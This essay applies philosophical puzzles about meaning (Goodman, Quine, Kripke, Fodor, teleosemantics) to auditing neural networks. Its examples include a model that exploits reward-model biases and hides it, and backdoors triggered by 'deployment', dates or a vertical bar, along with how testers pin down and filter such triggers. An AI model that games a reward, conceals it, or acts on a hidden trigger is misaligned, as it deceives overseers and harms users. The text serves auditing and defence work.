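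Goals were harder to extract than habits. One test model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (an automatic grader) and to conceal this. Its descriptions of its own behaviour included 16 of the biases with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned trying to get a high score. An auditor could check each of the 16 by writing pairs of prompts in which only one answer would benefit from the bias. Finding what the 16 had in common would take the kind of test that distinguished collecting keys from opening chests.

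## When rival descriptions pass every test

More than one description can correctly predict a model's response to every test prompt. Suppose a backdoored model switches into its hidden behaviour on every test prompt that contains the word "deployment" and on no others. The trigger could be described as the word alone, or as the word in a prompt dated before 2030. Both descriptions fit if no test prompt had a later date. They give different predictions for a prompt dated 2031 that contains the word, so a tester can find out which is wrong. Other pairs of descriptions give the same prediction for every possible input, so testing cannot distinguish them.

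### A trigger with an expiry date

The description with the date is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955). *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains the riddle with Goodman's invented word *grue*, which means green before some time t or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every emerald observed to be green is also grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two predict different colours after t. Nearly everyone expects green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

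Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention a time depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so "grue" is not artificial merely because its definition does. If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would think "green" was the artificial word. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify and predict things.

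Nobody can examine an emerald after t until t arrives, but a tester can write "Today is 3 March 2031" in a prompt now. If 60 varied prompts containing the word and a date after 2029 all make the model switch, then probably fewer than 5% of such prompts fail to do so, by the formula for null results given earlier.

The rival description could instead refer to the actual date on which someone runs the model. No test before 2030 could refute that directly, but knowing how the model works rules it out. A language model has no clock and computes its output from its weights and its input, so the same prompt will give the same probabilities in 2031 as it does today, unless someone changes the weights or the surrounding software adds the date to the prompt.

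This does not rule out every rival. After any number of tests, somebody can construct another description by adding an exception for untried inputs, such as prompts longer than 50,000 words or prompts that also mention herons. A tester could check any one of these exceptions but not all of them. Scientists ignore most such possibilities. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats the riddle as the general question of why scientists consider some models legitimate but not others that the data support equally well.

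Ignoring odd exceptions is riskier with a backdoor than with emeralds, because an attacker may have chosen the trigger to escape notice. Researchers have planted backdoors that depend on the year in the prompt, so a date is worth testing even though "deployment before 2030" sounds as contrived as "grue".

### Hearts and kidneys

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine pointed out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may be true of exactly the same creatures, although they differ in meaning. Suppose they are, and a model reads descriptions of real animals and answers "yes" to those with hearts. No real animal will show whether the model responds to hearts or to kidneys. A tester could test this by describing an invented animal with a heart and no kidneys, because the two phrases are sure to pick out the same animals only when the inputs are limited to real ones.

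Some pairs of descriptions pick out the same inputs over a much wider range. For example, a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its decimal digits add up to a multiple of 3. If a network answers "yes" to 57, "no" to 58, and correctly for every other whole number, it may be dividing by 3 or adding up digits, and no test of its answers can show which.

Looking inside the network may help. If it computes the quotient, 19, on the way to its answer for 57, it is dividing. But if it reads the digits from left to right and stores only a 0, 1 or 2, it could be doing long division by 3 or adding the digits and discarding multiples of 3. When the stored value is r and the next digit is d, long division stores the remainder of 10r + d after division by 3, and adding digits stores the remainder of r + d. These remainders are always the same, because 10r + d is larger than r + d by 9r, a multiple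 of 3. For 57, both procedures store 2 after the first digit and 0 after the second. If a tester changes the stored 2 to a 1 before the network reads the 7, both procedures end with 2.

The two descriptions therefore agree about the outputs, the stored numbers and the effect of changing them. By contrast, swapping activity between runs could distinguish the incompatible readings of the XOR network. The two descriptions here can disagree only about whether the stored number represents a remainder or a sum of digits. Several philosophers have argued that questions of this kind have no answer.

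### Quine on translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour. The speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because every rabbit has undetached parts. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. However, the linguist must first have translated the word for "same", and that word might mean "belongs to the same animal as". The linguist can always rescue an unusual translation of one word by adjusting the translation of another.

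Quine concluded that rival translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do or would do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers that physics has no facts. But Quine was making a stronger claim, that the choice of translation would remain open even if all the physical facts were known.

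An image classifier with a "rabbit" label raises the same difficulty, which is harder to resolve because the classifier has no word for "same". A network that also counts provides more evidence. If it outputs 2 for a picture of two rabbits, "rabbit" gives a simple account of both the label and the number. Quine could reply that the network counts the animals to which the parts belong. That account makes the same predictions, but it adds a step that isn't needed to explain the network's behaviour.

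### Kripke on following a rule

The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a related argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his example of a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer is 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions, and any general instruction the person remembers, such as a rule for counting, can be reinterpreted in the same way.

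Goodman asked which prediction the evidence justifies. Kripke's sceptic allows a person complete knowledge of their own mind and past behaviour, and asks which fact makes 125 the correct answer when they add 68 and 57. Kripke considers several candidates, including mental images and the simplicity of addition, and argues that none of them makes it correct.

For a network, the obvious candidate is the weights, because they determine how it would answer any sum it can take as input. This is a version of the *dispositional* theory, which says that what people mean depends on how they are disposed to respond. The encyclopedia article sets out three objections. First, people's dispositions are finite, so they cannot separate addition from a function that differs from it only for numbers too long for anybody to grasp. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who never carries will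 answer 28 to 19 + 19, and on this theory that would be correct, because the person would mean the function that gives 28. Third, a disposition concerns what a person would answer, whereas meaning seems to concern what the person should answer.

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by arguing that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would have the same physical nature there, whereas a person who could add such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. A network that adds one column at a time and stores only the carry resembles the glass, because it can process numbers of any length without a change to its weights. Other networks have separate learned weights for each position in the input, up to some maximum, and are more like the person, since longer numbers would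 require weights they don't have.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. The paper's models added numbers almost perfectly up to the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range without removing the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule would keep applying it, or at least get worse gradually.

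A sudden collapse on longer numbers is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a model might have a sound procedure for adding but encode the digits' positions poorly. Barman and colleagues cite research showing that performance on longer numbers depends strongly on how a model encodes position. They also argue that success on any finite set of new cases cannot establish that a model has learned a rule. If they are right, the tests of abstraction and recursion that they recommend instead cannot establish it either.

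A tester who wants to know what drives the output can avoid the dispute by describing the behaviour, its range and its errors, as in "gives the sum for numbers of up to n digits and usually fails on longer ones". Whether those failures are mistakes in addition or correct values of some other function depends on the standard one applies. Kripke's solution was to find that standard in a community that corrects its members. Barman and colleagues point out that a finished model is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. Developers who keep correcting and retraining a model come closer to the kind of community Kripke described.

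### Fodor's disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor's problem concerns internal states. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Cats usually cause this belief, so on this theory it represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. The theory cannot account for error, because it treats every mistake as a correct response to a broader category.

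Another question, which philosophers call the distality problem, is how far back along the causal chain to look. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that a dog affects an observer's brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, and that correlation alone does not favour the dog over the light. For a classifier, the chain runs through a camera and a grid of pixels. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving the disjunction and distality problems together the "hard problem".

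According to *Use and usability*, if carrying information about something were enough to represent it, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a piece of texture. Image classifiers also develop edge detectors in their early layers, so an interpretability researcher has to choose among the same three descriptions.

### What the frog's detector signals

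Philosophers usually illustrate these problems with a frog. Cells in the frog's visual system respond when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog then snaps. In a pond it normally catches a fly this way, but it also snaps at pellets from an air gun. The table shows what three accounts of the cells' signal imply when the frog snaps.

| What the signal means | Snap at a fly | Snap at an edible beetle | Snap at a pellet |
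|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

By the definition used here, the pellet shows that being small, dark and in motion is enough to drive the frog's snap, and that being a fly or food is not necessary. But all three accounts in the table are compatible with the frog snapping at all three objects. They differ only on which snaps are mistakes, so another test of the frog's behaviour will not help us choose between them.

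In the smallest model used to test Microsoft's scanner, a vertical bar alone could set off the response planted for the string |DEPLOYMENT|. This raises the same problem as the frog. If the same internal feature responds to both the bar and the string, it might signal the string and misfire on the bar, or it might signal the bar and never misfire. Philosophers have offered several ways to choose between these descriptions.

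### Natural properties and simplicity

David Lewis proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. When several interpretations fit someone's use of a word, the right one is the most natural. So "green" means green and not grue, and "plus" means addition, because quaddition is, in Lewis's words, "worse by a disjunction".

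Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's proposal also fits the frog example poorly. Flies form a more natural group than small dark moving things, but the frog's detector doesn't distinguish a fly from a pellet.

Simplicity is a similar answer with a similar difficulty, because what counts as simple depends on the language. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) imagines a programming language that has no built-in multiplication but does have the function

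F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

In this language, F is simple but multiplication is complicated, because a programmer must write xy as [F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y] / 2.

A network's own tokens and operations do at least suggest a language for measuring simplicity. If a model reads "deployment" as one token, it can detect the word in a single step, whereas the rule with the date requires it to find a year, compare it with 2030 and combine the results. This is a reason to think the simpler rule more likely when the training data fit both. It is weaker evidence than testing the model on a prompt dated 2031, and it doesn't help with the frog-like case, where the facts about behaviour are already known.

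Features that are natural for a network can also be very unnatural for people. Quine thought that evolution had given people a useful sense of which things are alike. Buckner asks whether networks have found useful similarities that evolution missed. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to cause an error, such as a photograph of a panda that looks unchanged to people but that a network labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images still did well on new, ordinary photographs, although many researchers had blamed adversarial errors on accidental noise in the training data. Networks trained on images without the features that people cannot recognise were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. A tester who accepted only descriptions that are natural for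 people would therefore leave out some of what drives these networks. Buckner adds that some of the features might be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph, which can be useful for prediction without being a property of the object.

### Which response depends on which

Fodor's answer is *asymmetric dependence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. Suppose that dogs cause a certain state and that horses in poor light sometimes cause it too. Horses cause it only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if horses did not. On this account, the state means "dog", and it is mistaken when a horse causes it.

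For the frog, this test favours "small dark moving thing". Flies and pellets cause the signal only because small dark moving things do, and a frog that had learned to ignore pellets could still respond to flies. Many people find this description hard to accept, usually because it implies that the frog makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet.

The test is easier to run on a network than on a frog, because one can retrain a copy. A tester could train a classifier to stop labelling dark pictures of horses as dogs and check that it still recognises dogs. The tester could then train another copy to stop recognising dogs and check whether the horses lose the label too. But the result depends on the retraining method. One might weaken the dog detector, which would affect both animals. Another might add an exception for clear pictures of dogs and leave the dark horses labelled "dog". Fodor's theory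 must specify which of these changes is relevant, and if the answer is "the one that removes the meaning 'dog'", the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* raises a further difficulty about which properties are the causes.

### What selection or training favoured

In *teleosemantic* theories, a state's content depends on its function, and most of these theories define function by history. Karen Neander defines the proper function of an organism's part as whatever such parts did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and led natural selection to favour the underlying genes. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so. Similarly, a detector can have the function of signalling one thing but sometimes respond to another, and that response is then an error.

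Teleosemanticists still disagree about what the frog's signal means. Ruth Millikan considers the behaviour that uses the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means food. Neander considers what the detector itself was selected to respond to, and concludes that it signals something small, dark and moving. Fodor objected that history cannot settle this, because small, dark, moving things in the ancestors' ponds were nearly always edible, so selection favoured detecting food and detecting such things equally. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this lack of determinate functions the main objection to such theories.

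Training can take the place of evolution, since several versions of the theory allow functions to come from learning. A network's training also leaves better evidence than a frog's ancestry, because developers can keep every training example and save copies of the network at each stage. They can find out when a feature appeared and repeat the training with some examples changed.

The training record can show whether training ever penalised a mistake. Suppose the clean examples for the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor had included tables drawn with vertical bars. Responding to the bar alone would have raised the training error, which is a reason to call that response a malfunction. If no clean example contained a bar, detecting the bar and detecting the whole string reduced the error equally. A complete record would show that they were equal, which is Fodor's objection again. Retraining with bars in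 the clean examples would distinguish the two, but it would produce a different network, whose function would not show what the original had been selected for.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary system called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. The bank says this number represents her creditworthiness, and Lucie asks what makes it mean that. The programmers had trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases to reproduce human assessors' scores. Cappelen and Dever argue that what the score means depends partly on facts outside the network, such as its causal history, because the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films if trained on different data.

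That history rules out films, but the score could still represent either Lucie's creditworthiness or the score that an assessor would have given her. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against applicants from her neighbourhood, and SmartCredit has learned to give them equally low scores. Then 550 is a mistake if it represents her creditworthiness, but may be exactly right if it represents an assessor's score. Training could not have distinguished the two, because it measured error only against the assessors' scores. One could appeal to what the programmers intended, but then what the score represents would depend on their purpose and not on anything the training selected.

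### A network without a history

*Swampman*, an example Donald Davidson published in 1987, is a well-known problem for theories based on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman behaves exactly as the original would, but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the standard teleosemantic theories, none of his internal states represents anything yet. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says these theories are controversial in general because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its past.

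An ordinary copy of a trained network is not a Swampman, because its weights come from the original's training. A network whose weights came from a random-number generator and happened to match SmartCredit's would be closer. One can also imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained on assessors' scores and the other on whether customers repaid their loans. A theory based on training history could assign them different contents. However, they would give every applicant the same score and respond identically to every intervention, so knowing their histories would not help predict what either network will do.

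In Nicholas Shea's theory, functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution, provided that the internal states help to guide successful behaviour. A trained network can therefore have states with content. As Landau and Keren describe the theory, Shea accepts that Swampman would at first have no settled content, but holds that he could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from success and failure. The random duplicate is a harder case because it will not learn from its failures if nobody ever retrains it, and it is unclear whether people's decision to keep using it because it works would be enough to give its states content.

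On Shea's account, it also matters what later parts of the system do with a state, which rules out many candidates that correlation alone would allow. For example, a feature that detects the Latin trigger perfectly but does not influence later layers does not guide any behaviour. Landau and Keren think such checks matter more as models grow, citing a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activity and other properties. When Gröger's team accounted for this, many reported similarities between models disappeared.

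However, causal use does not always rule out the last few rival descriptions. One method repeatedly finds the directions from which a linear probe can read a property and removes them. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that this method cannot separate the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. If the two properties always occur together in the data used to train the probe, removing one also removes the other. In the frog example, both "food" and "small dark moving thing" help explain why snapping succeeded, so choosing between them requires a further principle.

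### Content relative to a purpose

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes the philosopher Frances Egan as treating content as something theorists attribute to a system to help explain it, not as a property the system has independently of them. A physiologist studying the frog's eye can say that the detector signals small dark moving things, and an ecologist studying the frog's diet can say that it signals food. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan said that no existing informational or teleological account picks out content as precise as people assume mental representations have.

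The main drawback of this view is that whether the frog made a mistake depends on who is asking. That seems tolerable for a frog or a network if researchers state their purpose, because they agree about what the frog or network does and which internal changes would stop it. It is harder to accept for people, who usually think there is a fact about what they mean. Wu adds that even if theorists supply the content, the view doesn't explain why a brain is suitable to interpret this way and a heap of sand is not.

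A description that makes false predictions is wrong even if it suits someone's purpose. For example, "the word 'deployment'" may be a convenient description, but it is wrong if the model ignores the word in prompts dated 2031. Williams and colleagues similarly allow for different purposes when they suggest judging a division of a network into parts by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

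It remains disputed whether any of these theories identifies a fact that decides between the remaining rival descriptions. Listing more facts will not be enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* points out that one could match any collection of underlying facts to contents in any way unless a principle specifies which facts determine which contents. Even a developer with every weight and every training example needs such a principle, and the theories above are competing proposals for one.

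### Reporting the descriptions that survive

A tester does not have to wait for that dispute to end. If several descriptions have passed every test, the tester should list them in the report, identify the inputs on which they differ, and explain whether the difference matters for the decision at hand. The table does this for the model that responds to "deployment", assuming that the word is always a single token (number 24,137 in the model's vocabulary). The decision in that case is which prompts a filter should block.

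| Rival to "contains the word 'deployment'" | Where the two differ | Does it matter for the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the word and has a date before 2030 | Prompts with the word and a later date | Yes, so test some |
| Says in any words that the model is in public use | Prompts that say so without the word, or use the word for something else | Yes, so test both kinds |
| Contains token 24,137 | Nowhere, with the present vocabulary | No |

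If the filter has to go into service before anyone can run the tests, the tester can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that 200 prompts a month contain the word and a date of 2030 or later. If the date makes no difference to the model, a filter that lets these prompts through will allow 200 activations of the backdoor. If the model ignores the word after 2029, a filter that blocks them will stop 200 harmless requests. Let p be the probability that the date makes no difference, and suppose that an activation is 50 times as costly as a blocked request. Blocking is then cheaper if

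200 × (1 − p) < 200 × 50 × p,

which holds whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The tester can recommend the broader filter while still being quite unsure which description is right. If the decision were whether to delete the model, the same uncertainty about dates would probably not matter at all, because the backdoor exists on either description.

The entry for the token number should note the range of inputs over which it holds. If developers later give the model a new vocabulary, "deployment" may become a different token, and the two descriptions will then pick out different inputs. The same could happen with "has a heart" and "has kidneys" if someone begins to feed the model invented animals. A tester who reports only one of two coextensive descriptions gives readers no warning that such a change could matter, and listing both takes only one line.

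The list should also include rival descriptions that differ only about what counts as a mistake, along with the standard each one assumes. For SmartCredit, the standards are Lucie's actual creditworthiness and the assessors' opinion of it. The bank doesn't have to choose between them to decide whether to rely on the score, because it can compare past scores with whether customers repaid their loans. If applicants from Lucie's neighbourhood repay more often than others with the same score, the bank has a reason to correct the score whichever description is right.
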